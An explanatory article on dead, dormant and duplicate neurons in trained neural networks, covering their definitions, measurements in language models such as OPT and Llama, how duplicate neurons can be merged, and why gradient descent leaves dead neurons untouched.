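# Dead, dormant and duplicate neurons in trained neural networks

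## What are dead, dormant and duplicate neurons?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function built from many small units called neurons. Training adjusts the numbers, called weights, that connect them. After training, some neurons contribute little or nothing. A dead neuron outputs zero on every input in a specified dataset. A dormant neuron's average output is tiny compared with the average for its layer. Duplicate neurons produce identical or proportional outputs, so the network could work with only one of them. Researchers have reported dead neurons in large language models and dormant ones in agents that learn to play video games.

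One might infer from these neurons that gradient descent, the standard training method, does not select for or against idle capacity, meaning neurons and weights that could be removed from the current network without changing its outputs. Whether this is a sound inference depends largely on the type of neuron. Deleting a neuron that never affects the output changes nothing, but deleting one that rarely affects it causes errors on a few inputs. Deleting one of two duplicates changes the output wherever that neuron was active, unless the remaining neuron's weights are also adjusted.

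### Neurons, layers and gradient steps

A neuron multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by an incoming weight and adds up the results, usually together with a constant, the bias. This sum is the pre-activation. A fixed activation function turns it into the neuron's activation, which then goes to the next layer through the outgoing weights. For a network with one hidden layer and a single output, the whole computation is

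f(x) = d + a₁h(w₁·x + b₁) + a₂h(w₂·x + b₂) + …

where h is the activation function, wᵢ and bᵢ are the incoming weights and bias of neuron i, aᵢ is its outgoing weight, and d is the bias of the output.

In language models, these neurons are in the feed-forward layers. A transformer, the architecture behind most large language models, alternates between attention, which moves information between positions in a text, and a feed-forward layer, which works on each position separately. *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (Shazeer, 2020) gives the original form of that layer as max(0, xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂, which is a linear map, an activation function, then a second linear map. A neuron is one coordinate of the vector between the two maps. Its incoming weights are a column of W₁ and its outgoing weights are a row of W₂. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) explains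 that when a neuron is active, the layer multiplies that row by the activation and adds the result to the running vector that represents the current position, so an inactive neuron adds nothing.

The ReLU, max(0, x), returns its input when positive and zero otherwise. In *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed a smoother alternative, the GELU, which multiplies x by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The SiLU, or Swish, is also smooth and multiplies x by the S-shaped logistic function of x. SwiGLU gives each neuron two sets of incoming weights, which produce two weighted sums. One sum passes through a SiLU and acts as a gate, and the neuron's activation is the product of that gate and the other sum. According to *Prox* (2026), gated layers have largely superseded ReLU and GELU, and SwiGLU is the most common choice (Qwen3, Llama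 3 and Mistral all use it). The definition of a dead neuron fits ReLU best, so it is harder to apply to these newer layers.

Training needs a loss, a single number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on a batch of examples. The gradient contains the loss's derivative with respect to each weight, which is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight increases. A gradient step moves each weight slightly in the direction opposite to its derivative. Tutorials such as *Understanding LSTM* (2019) write the change as ΔW = −η ∂E/∂W, where E is the loss and the learning rate η sets the step size.

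### Dead and rarely firing neurons

Voita and colleagues studied the OPT models, a family of language models that use ReLU, and counted a neuron as dead if it never activated on more than 20 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Their text included encyclopedia articles, mathematics problems, program code, court opinions and medical abstracts. They point out that such a neuron could be unable to activate, or it could respond to a pattern so rare that the data did not contain it. If tokens were independent, which they are not, a neuron that activates on average once in 7 million tokens would still have about a 5% chance of never activating in 20 million.

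A neuron that rarely fires can still have a specific function. Voita and colleagues describe token detectors, which respond to one to five particular tokens and almost nothing else. One of them, in the tenth layer of the 66-billion-parameter OPT model, fires on "school", "School", "schools", "schooling" and a few other variants. It looks the same as a dead neuron on text that never mentions schools.

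Whether a neuron counts as dead depends on how much data one checks, and studies differ widely in the amount they use. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) calls a neuron dead for a given training step if it was inactive throughout that step, which covers just over a million tokens. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studies sparse autoencoders, which researchers train to break a model's activations into separate features. It uses windows of ten to fifty million tokens, because a check on a single batch often marks rare features as dead.

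### Dormant neurons

Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, wanted a measure that would also catch neurons with very weak activity. They worked with reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. Their score takes the absolute value of a neuron's activation, averages it over a set of inputs, and divides by the average of the same quantity across the layer:

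score of neuron i = (mean |activation of i|) / (layer average of mean |activation|)

A neuron is τ-dormant if its score is at or below a threshold τ.

Suppose a layer has four neurons, with mean absolute activations of 2.0, 1.5, 0.49 and 0.01. The layer's average is 1, so each neuron's score equals its mean absolute activation. Sokar and colleagues used thresholds of 0, 0.025 and 0.1 in various experiments. Only the last neuron is dormant at 0.025 or 0.1, and none is at 0.

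Sokar and colleagues mistakenly write that they normalise the scores to sum to 1 within a layer. Their formula makes the scores average 1 (in the example they sum to 4). One of their agents has a layer of 512 hidden units. If its scores summed to 1, the average score would be about 0.002, and a threshold of 0.025 would count as dormant every neuron up to nearly 13 times as active as the average, which is almost the whole layer. Under the printed formula, 0.025 means 2.5% of the layer's average, which is surely what they intended.

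At τ = 0 a neuron is dormant only if it outputs zero on every input in the sample, so for that sample dormant and dead mean the same thing. But Sokar and colleagues estimated scores for the game-playing agents from only 64 inputs at a time, and a neuron that fires on 1% of inputs has a slightly better than even chance of outputting zero on all 64. They found roughly the same percentage of dormant neurons when they varied the sample from 32 to 1,024 inputs, which suggests that few of their dormant neurons were ones that fire rarely and happened not to fire on the sample.

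With a positive threshold, a neuron can count as dormant either because it fires weakly or because it fires rarely. For example, a neuron that outputs 50 on one input in 10,000 and zero on the rest has a mean output of 0.005. In a layer whose average is 1, it counts as dormant at a threshold of 0.025, even though it may well be the most active neuron in the layer when it fires.

The score also doesn't depend on a neuron's outgoing weights. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by 0.01 and its outgoing weights by 100 leaves the network computing exactly the same function. In the example, doing this to the neuron with a mean activation of 0.49 lowers that mean to 0.0049 and its score to about 0.006, so the neuron becomes dormant although its effect on the output is unchanged. A low score therefore suggests, but doesn't prove, that a neuron matters little.

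Papers also use "dormant" to mean different things, so percentages of dormant neurons from two papers may not be comparable. *Simplicial Embeddings Improve Sample Efficiency in Actor-Critic Agents* (2025) cites Sokar and colleagues for its measure of dormancy but counts neurons whose activation falls below a fixed cutoff, such as 0.00001. By that standard, the neuron at 0.01 is not dormant. If the whole layer's activations shrank a millionfold, all four neurons would count as dormant, but their scores under the original formula would not change.

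### Cases that strain the definitions

A neuron can be active all the time and carry no information. A ReLU neuron with incoming weights of zero and a bias of 3 outputs 3 for every input. It is not dead, and its score may be the highest in the layer, but deleting it need not change the network's output. If its outgoing weight to some unit in the next layer is 0.5, adding 1.5 to that unit's bias makes up for the loss. Serra, Kumar and Ramalingam (2020), in *Lossless Compression of Deep Neural Networks*, build this step into an algorithm that shrinks ReLU networks while preserving their outputs. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023) includes a measure of usefulness that subtracts a neuron's average activation from its current one and multiplies the difference by the size of the outgoing weights, so a constant neuron's usefulness is zero.

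The same product is zero for a neuron that fires strongly but has outgoing weights of zero. Neither the definition of a dead neuron nor the dormancy score identifies such a neuron. ReDo, a repair for dormant neurons proposed by Sokar and colleagues, can produce this case because it gives dormant neurons new random incoming weights and sets their outgoing weights to zero. Right after the reset, such a neuron can fire and be classed as healthy while having no effect on the output.

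Whether a neuron is dead depends on the data. A neuron that fires on program code but never on English prose is dead on a dataset of novels, but not on the mixture that Voita and colleagues used. *Sharing Matters* (2024) found that, in a test of factual recall, fewer than 10% of the neurons that language models left inactive stayed inactive across all the examples. Serra and colleagues call two networks locally equivalent on a domain if their outputs agree for every input in that domain. To establish this for every input rather than a sample, they use an optimisation program to bound the pre-activation that a neuron can reach anywhere in the domain, for instance over all images with pixel values between 0 and 1. If even the largest possible value is negative, the neuron is provably inactive there. They did this for layers of 25 to 100 neurons, far smaller than those of a language model.

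Under the strict definition, practically no GELU or SiLU neuron is ever dead, however little it contributes, because its output is almost never exactly zero. With a pre-activation of −3, a GELU neuron outputs about −0.004, and at −5 about −0.0000014. A SiLU neuron at −5 outputs about −0.03. *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) therefore uses a separate criterion for each family of functions: near-zero output for ReLU, output close to 1 or −1 for the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), which flattens out there, and low output relative to the rest of the batch for Swish. This is sensible, but each criterion needs a threshold, so being dead becomes a matter of degree.

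*The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* (2025) instead tests a neuron by deleting it, and counts it as activated on an input if the deletion shifts the model's resulting embedding, a vector of numbers, by at least a set amount. A neuron with zero outgoing weights correctly fails this test. A constant neuron can pass it, because deleting the neuron changes the output unless the biases are adjusted to compensate. Both neurons in a duplicate pair can also pass, although the network needs only one.

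### Duplicate neurons and how to merge them

Take two neurons with the same incoming weights w, counting the bias among them, and outgoing weights a₁ and a₂. Together they contribute

a₁h(w·x) + a₂h(w·x) = (a₁ + a₂)h(w·x)

to the next layer. One neuron with outgoing weight a₁ + a₂ therefore replaces both, on every input. If the outgoing weights are 0.7 and −0.2, the merged neuron has 0.5. The argument works for any activation function. Srinivas and Babu (2015), in *Data-free Parameter Pruning for Deep Neural Networks*, made this the basis of a pruning method, and they also tried leaving out the addition and simply deleting the second neuron. On a small spam classifier with 20 hidden neurons, the method then broke down completely.

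Two ReLU neurons can also be merged if their incoming weights and biases are proportional, because max(0, αx) = α max(0, x) for any positive α. If the second neuron's incoming weights and bias are α times those of the first, its activation is also α times the first's, and the merged outgoing weight is a₁ + αa₂. With α = 2 and the outgoing weights above, that is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. α has to be positive because two ReLU neurons with opposite incoming weights and biases are active on opposite sides of the same boundary.

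*On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) shows that this rescaling does not carry over to GELU, where the only factor that works is 1. Doubling a pre-activation from 1 to 2 raises the GELU's output from 0.84 to 1.95, whereas proportionality would give 1.68. The SwiGLU formula implies that two neurons with identical gate weights have proportional activations when their other incoming weights differ by any constant factor.

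For one simple kind of network there is a complete list of the ways in which a neuron can be superfluous. Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Proximity to Losslessly Compressible Parameters*, sets it out for networks with a single hidden layer of tanh units, building on a 1992 theorem by Sussmann. A smaller network can compute the same function if and only if some neuron has zero outgoing weights, some neuron has zero incoming weights, or two neurons have incoming weights and biases that are identical or exactly opposite. (Opposite weights qualify because tanh(−x) = −tanh(x), and the merged neuron takes the difference of the outgoing weights.)

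Serra and colleagues show that a ReLU neuron can also be removed if it is always active on the domain and its incoming weights are a linear combination of those of other always-active neurons. For example, if the third of three such neurons has incoming weights equal to the sum of the first two's, it is redundant, even though no two of the three are duplicates.

Duplicate neurons can also cancel each other out. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) describes groups of neurons with identical incoming weights whose outgoing weights sum to zero, say 0.7 and −0.7. Each neuron fires and has an effect on its own, but together they contribute nothing, so inspecting one neuron at a time would miss the redundancy. Such redundancy causes problems for statisticians who fit small networks. McInerney and Burke (2026) note in *Investigating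 Statistical Inference and Covariate Effects in Shallow Neural Networks* that redundant hidden units can obstruct the calculation behind their measures of uncertainty. With exact duplicates, this is because the data can determine the sum of the outgoing weights, a₁ + a₂, but not their individual values.

Two neurons rarely have exactly the same incoming weights, so in practice people search for near-duplicates. Srinivas and Babu bound the error from merging such a pair. Suppose the incoming weights of neurons i and j differ by the vector ε, and j has outgoing weight aⱼ. Removing j and adding aⱼ to i's outgoing weight then changes the output by a mean squared amount of at most aⱼ²‖ε‖² times the mean squared length of the input. The bound holds for ReLU and other increasing activation functions whose slope never exceeds 1. Merging therefore changes the output little when the two sets of incoming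 weights are very close or when aⱼ is very small.

Neurons with equal incoming weights have equal activations on every possible input, but neurons with different weights can also have equal activations throughout a dataset. For example, suppose two input features always take the same value in the data. A ReLU neuron with a weight of 1 on the first feature only will then match one with a weight of 1 on the second only, even though their weight vectors are at right angles. Merging the two neurons doesn't affect the network's output on that data, but it can change the output on inputs where the features differ. Dead neurons are an extreme case, since any two of them have activations of zero on every example, whatever their weights. A study that looks for duplicates by comparing activations therefore has to exclude dead neurons first.

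## How many neurons in language models never fire?

The share of neurons that never fire varies enormously between models. In some layers of the 66-billion-parameter OPT model, more than 70% of neurons never fired across more than 20 million tokens of text. In the Llama, Qwen and Mistral layers that researchers have checked, no more than 0.05% of neurons stayed close to zero throughout. These models use different activation functions, and differences in how "dead" was defined may account for some of the gap.

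### Dead neurons in the OPT models

Voita and colleagues made the first large measurement, on OPT models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. All the dead neurons were in the first half of the network. Larger models had a higher share of dead neurons, and their living neurons fired less often. Living neurons also fired least often in the layers with the most dead neurons.

Voita and colleagues suggest that early layers mostly represent simple, discrete things such as particular words. These are limited in number, so a large model has enough neurons for some words to have their own. Later layers represent a much wider range of meanings, and there are too few neurons for each to have its own. This explanation is plausible, but they infer it from the pattern of activity and don't test it separately.

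The 350-million-parameter model is an exception, with no dead neurons. All the OPT models use layer normalisation, which rescales the vector at each position to a standard size, but this model applies it after each attention and feed-forward block, while the others apply it before. This difference may well be the reason, but one model is not enough evidence to be sure. Testing it would require training two models that differ only in where the normalisation goes.

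### Token detectors and other rarely firing neurons

Many of the living neurons in OPT's early layers respond to only a handful of tokens. Voita and colleagues called a neuron a token detector if it met two conditions. First, one to five tokens had to account for at least 95% of the neuron's activations. Second, the tokens in that group that made the neuron fire at least 95% of the time they appeared had to account for 95% of its activations on their own.

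The 66-billion-parameter model has 5,351 token-detecting neurons. They detect no more than about 1,500 tokens in any one layer but over 10,000 in total, because each layer mostly detects different tokens from the layers below. Over 80% of these neurons add a vector that points away from the token they detect, which in effect helps to erase the current word as the model predicts the next one. So these neurons have a function even though they are silent almost all the time.

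Some other neurons activate only on the first few tokens of a text, whatever the text is about. Voita and colleagues noticed them while looking for dead neurons. A neuron that fires only at the first of 2,048 positions is active on about 0.05% of tokens. Researchers who took their tokens from the middle of documents would count it as dead.

### What zero firings can show

Suppose a neuron fires on a fraction p of tokens. If tokens were independent, it would stay silent through N of them with probability (1 − p)^N. Setting this probability to 5% gives the highest firing rate that is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with seeing no firings:

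p ≈ 3/N

For 20 million tokens, the limit is 1.5 firings per 10 million tokens. Voita and colleagues put OPT's training data at 180 billion tokens, 9,000 times the size of their sample. A neuron at the limit would fire about 27,000 times on that much text. It could be a detector for an uncommon surname and still not fire in the sample.

Real tokens are not independent, which makes the bound weaker. A surname may appear twenty times in one court opinion and then not at all in the next thousand documents. If a neuron's firings cluster in this way, the number of separate passages matters more than the number of tokens. Twenty million tokens make only about 10,000 passages of 2,048 tokens each. A neuron that fires somewhere in 3 of every 10,000 passages could therefore be missed. On the full training data it would fire in about 27,000 passages, possibly many times in each.

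The bound is more informative about a whole layer than about one neuron. If every neuron in a layer fired an average of 1.5 times per 10 million tokens, only about 5% of them would be silent on the sample. For 70% to be silent, at least 68% of the layer must fire less often than that or never. This calculation again treats tokens as independent. So most of the silent neurons in OPT's emptiest layers are either dead or extremely specialised.

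Counting activations can't separate neurons that never fire from neurons that respond to very rare patterns, however large the sample. Voita and colleagues argue that if the silent neurons do respond to very rare patterns, this strengthens their view that large models dedicate neurons to specific things. That is a reasonable defence of their explanation, but the distinction still matters a great deal to anyone who wants to know how much of the network can be removed.

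### Sparse activity is not the same as neuron death

Small samples of text exaggerate the number of dead neurons. *ReLU Strikes Back* (2023) found that about half the neurons in OPT-6.7B go unused over the first 150 tokens of a Wikipedia passage. In *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, Singh and Sajjad (2025) ran the same model on thousands of questions, comments and film reviews, and found that 23% of neurons were dead in the first layer, but only 0.24% in a middle layer and 0.14% in the last.

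Dead neurons are also easy to confuse with neurons that happen to be off at the moment. In *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, Li, You and colleagues (2022) studied a ReLU version of T5-Base, an older language model, in which only about 3% of neurons are active on an average token. To test whether a few neurons did all the firing and the rest were dead, they counted how often each neuron in the first layer fired over 409,600 tokens. Every neuron fired at least once. The least active fired on about 0.001% of tokens, or roughly four times, and 99% fired on more than 1% of tokens. They report similar results in the other layers.

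*BitSparse* (2026) reports that 92.7% of activations are zero in Nemotron-H-8B, which uses a squared ReLU. Dead neurons output zero on every token, so anywhere from none to 92.7% of the model's neurons could be dead on that text.

In *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers*, Wild and Anderson (2024) trained a six-layer transformer with 32,768 neurons per layer. They measured the share of neurons that fired on each token and the share that fired at least once in a batch of 8,192 tokens. Dividing the first share by the second gives the average firing rate of the neurons that fired at least once in the batch.

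| Layer | Active on an average token | Active anywhere in the batch | Average firing rate of neurons in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1% | 13.3% | 31% |
| 2 | 6.8% | 79.3% | 9% |
| 3 | 7.1% | 71.0% | 10% |
| 4 | 6.4% | 73.0% | 9% |
| 5 | 2.6% | 86.1% | 3% |
| 6 | 3.0% | 95.6% | 3% |

On a single token, the first and fifth layers have similar shares of active neurons, 4.1% and 2.6%. Over the whole batch, however, 13% of the first layer's neurons fire at least once, compared with 86% of the fifth's. Across the network, about 30% of neurons never fired in the batch. Most of them stopped firing during training, since 97% of the first layer's neurons had fired in the first training batch.

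The batch was small, so some of these neurons probably weren't dead. By the 3/N rule, a neuron could fire once in 2,700 tokens and still appear dead. The least active neuron that Li and colleagues found in T5 would have had about a 92% chance of appearing dead in a batch this size.

The count also depends on how the model is trained. When Wild and Anderson lowered the peak learning rate from 0.003 to 0.001, the share of the first layer in use rose from 13.3% to 37.4%, while the share of the third layer fell from 71.0% to 55.8%. A penalty on activations can also have a large effect. At the strength *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* recommends, more than 30% of neurons are silent for an entire training step of about a million tokens.

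In OPT's early layers, which have the most dead neurons, the living neurons fire most rarely. The dead neurons there might therefore be the extreme end of a range of increasingly specialised detectors. That explanation doesn't seem to fit the first layer of Wild and Anderson's model, which has the most silent neurons but whose remaining neurons fire most often, on 31% of tokens on average.

Wild and Anderson also tested whether the silent neurons mattered. At step 50,000 of a million-step training run, they forced the neurons that hadn't fired in the current batch to output zero from then on. This made no statistical difference to accuracy, but doing the same to an equal number of randomly chosen neurons made performance collapse.

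The result is strong evidence that this network could do without those neurons for the rest of training, but weaker evidence that they would never have fired. The other 70% of neurons kept learning and could have taken over any rare functions, and losing a few detectors for uncommon words would barely change overall accuracy.

### Models with smooth activation functions

Most current models don't use ReLU, so researchers can't simply look for neurons that output exactly zero. Singh and Sajjad counted a ReLU neuron as dead if its activation was exactly zero throughout a dataset, and a neuron with any other activation function as dead if its activation always stayed between −0.1 and 0.1. They examined the first, middle and last layers of each model.

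| Model | Activation function | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | ReLU | 23.35% | 0.24% | 0.14% |
| Phi-2 | GELU | 21.51% | 0.00% | 0.01% |
| Llama-2-7B | SiLU | 0.05% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Mistral-7B | SiLU | 0.02% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Qwen2.5 3B and 7B | SiLU | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

These percentages are for weights stored at the usual 16 bits. Singh and Sajjad's main question was whether quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits to save memory, creates more dead neurons. Quantizing to 8 or 4 bits changed no figure by much more than a tenth of a percentage point.

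SiLU may be the reason Phi-2 differs so much from the three SiLU families, as Singh and Sajjad suggest, but the threshold also affects the two functions differently. With a pre-activation of −2, a GELU neuron outputs about −0.05 and a SiLU neuron about −0.24, so a neuron whose pre-activation is always close to −2 would count as dead in Phi-2 and alive in Llama. Apart from pre-activations very close to zero, which qualify under both functions, the output is within the band only when the pre-activation is below about −1.5 for GELU or about −3.5 for SiLU. This difference could account for some of the gap between 21.5% and 0.05%. Repeating the count with several thresholds, or with thresholds set relative to each layer, would show how much.

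In the SiLU models, which have gated layers, Singh and Sajjad measured only the gate (the output of the activation function), not the neuron's full activation, which is the gate multiplied by a second weighted sum. A neuron whose second sum was always zero would contribute nothing, but it could still have a large gate value and count as alive. A neuron whose gate never leaves the band can also contribute if its second sum is large. For example, a gate of −0.1 and a second sum of 20 give an activation of −2.

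Another option is to treat a smooth neuron as off whenever its pre-activation is negative, as if it were a ReLU. By this standard, most neurons are off most of the time. *Mixture-of-Channels* (2025) reports that about 70% of the inputs to SiLU in LLaMA-2 are negative and describes the corresponding neurons as effectively suppressed.

However, there is good evidence that models compute with these negative values. In *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*, Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) selected the 1% of neurons in each layer whose pre-activation distributions were least like a bell curve. They replaced these neurons' negative pre-activations with zero, so the activation function output zero for negative inputs, as a ReLU does. They did this in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B, which all use SiLU.

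All three models got worse at predicting text and much worse at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The same change to a random 1% of neurons did much less damage. When Kong and colleagues instead altered the neurons closest to a bell curve, they had to change between 20% and 50% of each layer to match the original harm to text prediction. This larger change left grammatical accuracy largely intact, but in Llama it raised the average error on general question answering by about 11 percentage points, compared with about 4 for the original 1%.

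So the negative side of a smooth activation function affects the model's output for at least some neurons. Counting it as inactivity could class a neuron as dead when the model relies on it for grammar. The experiment doesn't show that every neuron uses its negative side, and the weak effect of changing a random 1% suggests that many neurons matter little individually.

Gated layers are another reason not to treat negative values as inactivity. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) explains that a neuron with a strongly positive gate has a strongly negative activation if its second sum is strongly negative. The neuron then subtracts its outgoing weights from the running vector instead of adding them, which has just as large an effect.

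*Sharing Matters* counts any activation at or below zero as inactive. In a model with a smooth activation function, this should overstate how many neurons are silent. Even so, of the neurons it classed as inactive in BLOOMZ-7B on a test of factual recall, fewer than 0.8% stayed inactive at every token of an input. This is very different from the result for OPT-6.7B, where half the neurons go unused over 150 tokens, but the two studies used different texts and defined their percentages differently.

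### The audit of Rnj-1 and Laguna-XS.2

In *Aurora*, a paper from Tilde Research, Dewulf, Pai and colleagues (2026) used another definition of a dead neuron. They examined two openly available models trained with Muon, an optimizer that can give some neurons persistently tiny updates. Rnj-1, from Essential AI, has 8.3 billion parameters and uses a gated layer with GELU. Laguna-XS.2 is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of many small feed-forward networks called experts, but its first feed-forward layer is an ordinary one that processes every token.

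Dewulf and colleagues describe a two-part test for Rnj-1. The first part measures how much a neuron would still be learning. They held the weights fixed, fed the model data for 1,000 steps and kept a running average of the gradients, which they used to calculate each neuron's leverage. Leverage is the squared length of the update that an idealised version of Muon would make to the neuron's incoming weights. A neuron passed this part if its leverage was below 1% of the average for both sets of incoming weights.

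The second part required the neuron's root-mean-square activation (the square root of its average squared activation) to be below 5% of the layer's median. A neuron counted as dead only if it met both criteria. The activity test is needed because a neuron that has finished learning something useful may also receive small gradients. In Rnj-1's later layers, a noticeable share of neurons had low leverage but large activations.

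By this test, about 1.1% of Rnj-1's 524,288 neurons were dead on each of four datasets (between 5,626 and 5,633 neurons). Most were in the early layers, and beyond layer ten, fewer than 0.1% of each layer's neurons were dead. In Laguna-XS.2, about 28.6% of the first layer's 8,192 neurons were dead, but Dewulf and colleagues found no dead neurons in the model's experts.

The datasets covered educational web pages, general web text, code and mathematics. In both models, over 99% of the neurons that were dead on any one dataset were dead on all of them. A neuron that specialised in code would fire on the code dataset, so specialisation by type of text can't explain why these neurons were dead.

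The audit's definition of "dead" doesn't rule out neurons that fire rarely everywhere. If a neuron is silent on 499 tokens out of 500 and its activation on the other one equals the layer's median, its root-mean-square activation is about 4.5% of the median, which is low enough to count as dead on the activity test. Since it contributes to so few tokens, it may well receive small gradients too. "Dead" in this audit therefore means weakly or rarely active, and barely learning. Voita and colleagues counted a neuron as dead only if it never activated over 20 million tokens, so the 1.1% in Rnj-1 can't be compared directly with the 70% in parts of OPT.

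Dewulf and colleagues present the audit only as preliminary support for what they saw in their own training runs. They chose thresholds that worked well on their own models, but these may not carry over to the audited ones. They had to use public datasets because they didn't have either model's training data. In their own runs, they define a dead neuron as one that receives little gradient and small updates throughout training, but a finished model shows only its state at the end. Because both models were trained with Muon, the audit can't show how many of these neurons would also have died under another optimizer.

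## Why does gradient descent leave a dead neuron where it is?

Gradient descent changes a weight only when a small change in that weight would change the loss. If a ReLU neuron's pre-activation is below zero on every training example, a small enough change in its weights leaves its output at zero and the loss unchanged. The gradient of the loss with respect to those weights is therefore zero, so it doesn't move the neuron towards firing or towards removal.

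### The gradient of a dead neuron

In a network with one hidden layer, neuron i has the pre-activation zᵢ = wᵢ·x + bᵢ and adds aᵢh(zᵢ) to the output f. Call the loss on one example ℓ, and let δ = ∂ℓ/∂f be the rate at which that loss changes as the output rises. The chain rule gives the gradients for the neuron's outgoing weight, incoming weights and bias:

∂ℓ/∂aᵢ = δ · h(zᵢ)

∂ℓ/∂wᵢ = δ · aᵢ · h′(zᵢ) · x

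∂ℓ/∂bᵢ = δ · aᵢ · h′(zᵢ)

The gradient for the outgoing weight has the activation h(zᵢ) as a factor. The gradients for the incoming weights and bias have the factor h′(zᵢ), the slope of the activation function at the current pre-activation. When the pre-activation is negative, a ReLU's output and slope are both zero, so all three gradients are zero, whatever the value of δ. In a deeper network, a sum over the units the neuron feeds replaces δaᵢ, but the factors h(zᵢ) and h′(zᵢ) remain.

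Suppose a ReLU neuron has two inputs between 0 and 1, incoming weights of 0.6 and −0.4, and a bias of −2. Its pre-activation is at most 0.6 − 2 = −1.4, when the first input is 1 and the second is 0. ReLU has zero slope for negative inputs, so the chain rule multiplies by zero when computing the gradient for this neuron's weights, and that gradient is zero however large the network's error is.

With a bias of −0.5, the same neuron would have a pre-activation of 0.1 at that point and would fire on about 2% of inputs spread evenly over the range. Say its outgoing weight is 0.5 and the network's output there is too low, with δ = −1. The gradients for the bias and the first weight are then both −0.5. A step with a learning rate of 0.1 raises the bias to −0.45 and the first weight to 0.65, which doubles the pre-activation to 0.2. So a neuron that rarely fires can still learn from the few examples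 that activate it.

A neuron that fires but has an outgoing weight of zero isn't stuck either. Its incoming weights get no gradient at first, because aᵢ = 0, but its outgoing weight gets a gradient of δh(zᵢ). After one step the outgoing weight is usually no longer zero, so the incoming weights can start to change too. Duplicate neurons are active, so they receive gradients like any others.

The zero-gradient argument strictly applies only to neurons that are silent on all the training data. Some of the OPT neurons that stayed silent in Voita and colleagues' sample may have fired elsewhere in the training text and received gradient updates there.

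### How neurons die during training

A single oversized step can kill a neuron. Suppose the example neuron has a bias of 0.5 and an outgoing weight of 0.5, and the network's output is far too high when both inputs are zero, with δ = 5. The gradient for the bias is 2.5, and the incoming weights have zero gradient because the inputs are zero. With a learning rate of 0.1, the bias falls to 0.25 and the neuron still fires on about 95% of inputs. With a learning rate of 1, the bias falls to −2, which kills the neuron. At that same rate, an equally large error in the other direction would raise the bias to 3, but the neuron would then fire on every input, so later gradients could correct it.

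*Synaptic Stripping* (2023) identifies large updates, from high learning rates or momentum, as perhaps the most common cause of dead neurons. In *Detecting Dead Weights and Units in Neural Networks*, Evci (2018) deliberately killed a single unit by raising its learning rate partway through training. The unit usually stayed dead for the rest of the run, although some attempts to kill ReLU units failed.

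Small steps can have the same result. If a neuron's firing mostly increases the loss, successive steps lower its bias until it no longer fires on any example. Random variation between batches can also push a neuron over the boundary. Dufort-Labbé, D'Oro and colleagues (2024), in *Maxwell's Demon at Work*, model this as a random walk that stops for good when it reaches zero. A neuron that starts at distance w₀ from the boundary is still alive at time t with probability

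erf(w₀ / √(2ηt))

where η is the learning rate and erf is the error function from statistics. When the typical distance walked, √(ηt), equals w₀, about 68% of neurons are still alive. When it is ten times w₀, only 8% are.

In this model every neuron eventually dies, which doesn't happen in practice. Dufort-Labbé and colleagues trained the image classifier ResNet-18 and found that the number of dead neurons jumped early in training and then levelled off. They suggest that once the network fits its training data almost perfectly, the gradients of live neurons also shrink to zero, so no more neurons die.

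They also tested whether random variation alone could kill neurons. In a small network that classified handwritten digits, they subtracted the full-dataset gradient from each single-example gradient and trained on the remainder, which was pure noise. About as many neurons died as under ordinary SGD. In ResNet-18, higher learning rates and smaller batches, which both make training noisier, killed more neurons. Wider layers lost a larger share of their neurons, much as larger OPT models had a larger share of dead neurons.

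*The effect of Target Normalization and Momentum on Dying ReLU* (2020) reports that neuron death is also related to the task, specifically to the scale of the values that the network has to predict. In image classifiers, Douglas and Yu's *Why ReLU Units Sometimes Die* (2018) found that units in layers without skip connections generally fired on less than half of inputs by the end of training, and that units closer to the output tended to fire less often. This trend doesn't carry over to every architecture, since OPT's dead neurons were all in the first half of the network.

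### Neurons and networks that are dead from the start

Initialization can leave a neuron dead before training begins. For example, a neuron max(0, wx + b) with a single input x between −1 and 1 has a pre-activation of at most |w| + b, so it is dead if b is below −|w|. When w and b come from the same normal distribution centred on zero, the probability of this is one in four.

Shin and Karniadakis (2019), in *Trainability of ReLU networks and Data-dependent Initialization*, show how this affects a network learning the function |x|. Two hidden neurons are enough, because |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x), but both have to be alive. The probability that at least one starts out dead is 1 − 0.75², or about 44%. In their test, only one of five networks with two hidden neurons reached zero training error, while all five networks with ten did. Extra neurons help here by making it more likely that enough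 start out alive.

Lu, Shin and colleagues (2019), in *Dying ReLU and Initialization*, had studied a more extreme failure, in which a whole network starts out dead and gives the same output for every input. With weights drawn symmetrically around zero, each neuron has an even chance of being inactive on a given input, so a layer of N neurons blocks that input completely with probability (1/2)^N. A dead network has to block every input, so for L layers, including the output layer, the probability of this is at most

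1 − (1 − (1/2)^N)^(L−1)

For a ten-layer network, the upper limit on the probability of a dead network is about 92% with two neurons per layer and 0.9% with ten. Lu and colleagues also proved that if the width stays fixed, this probability approaches 1 as depth grows. No gradient-based method can revive a dead network. Training can adjust only the network's constant output, which becomes the average of the targets under squared error.

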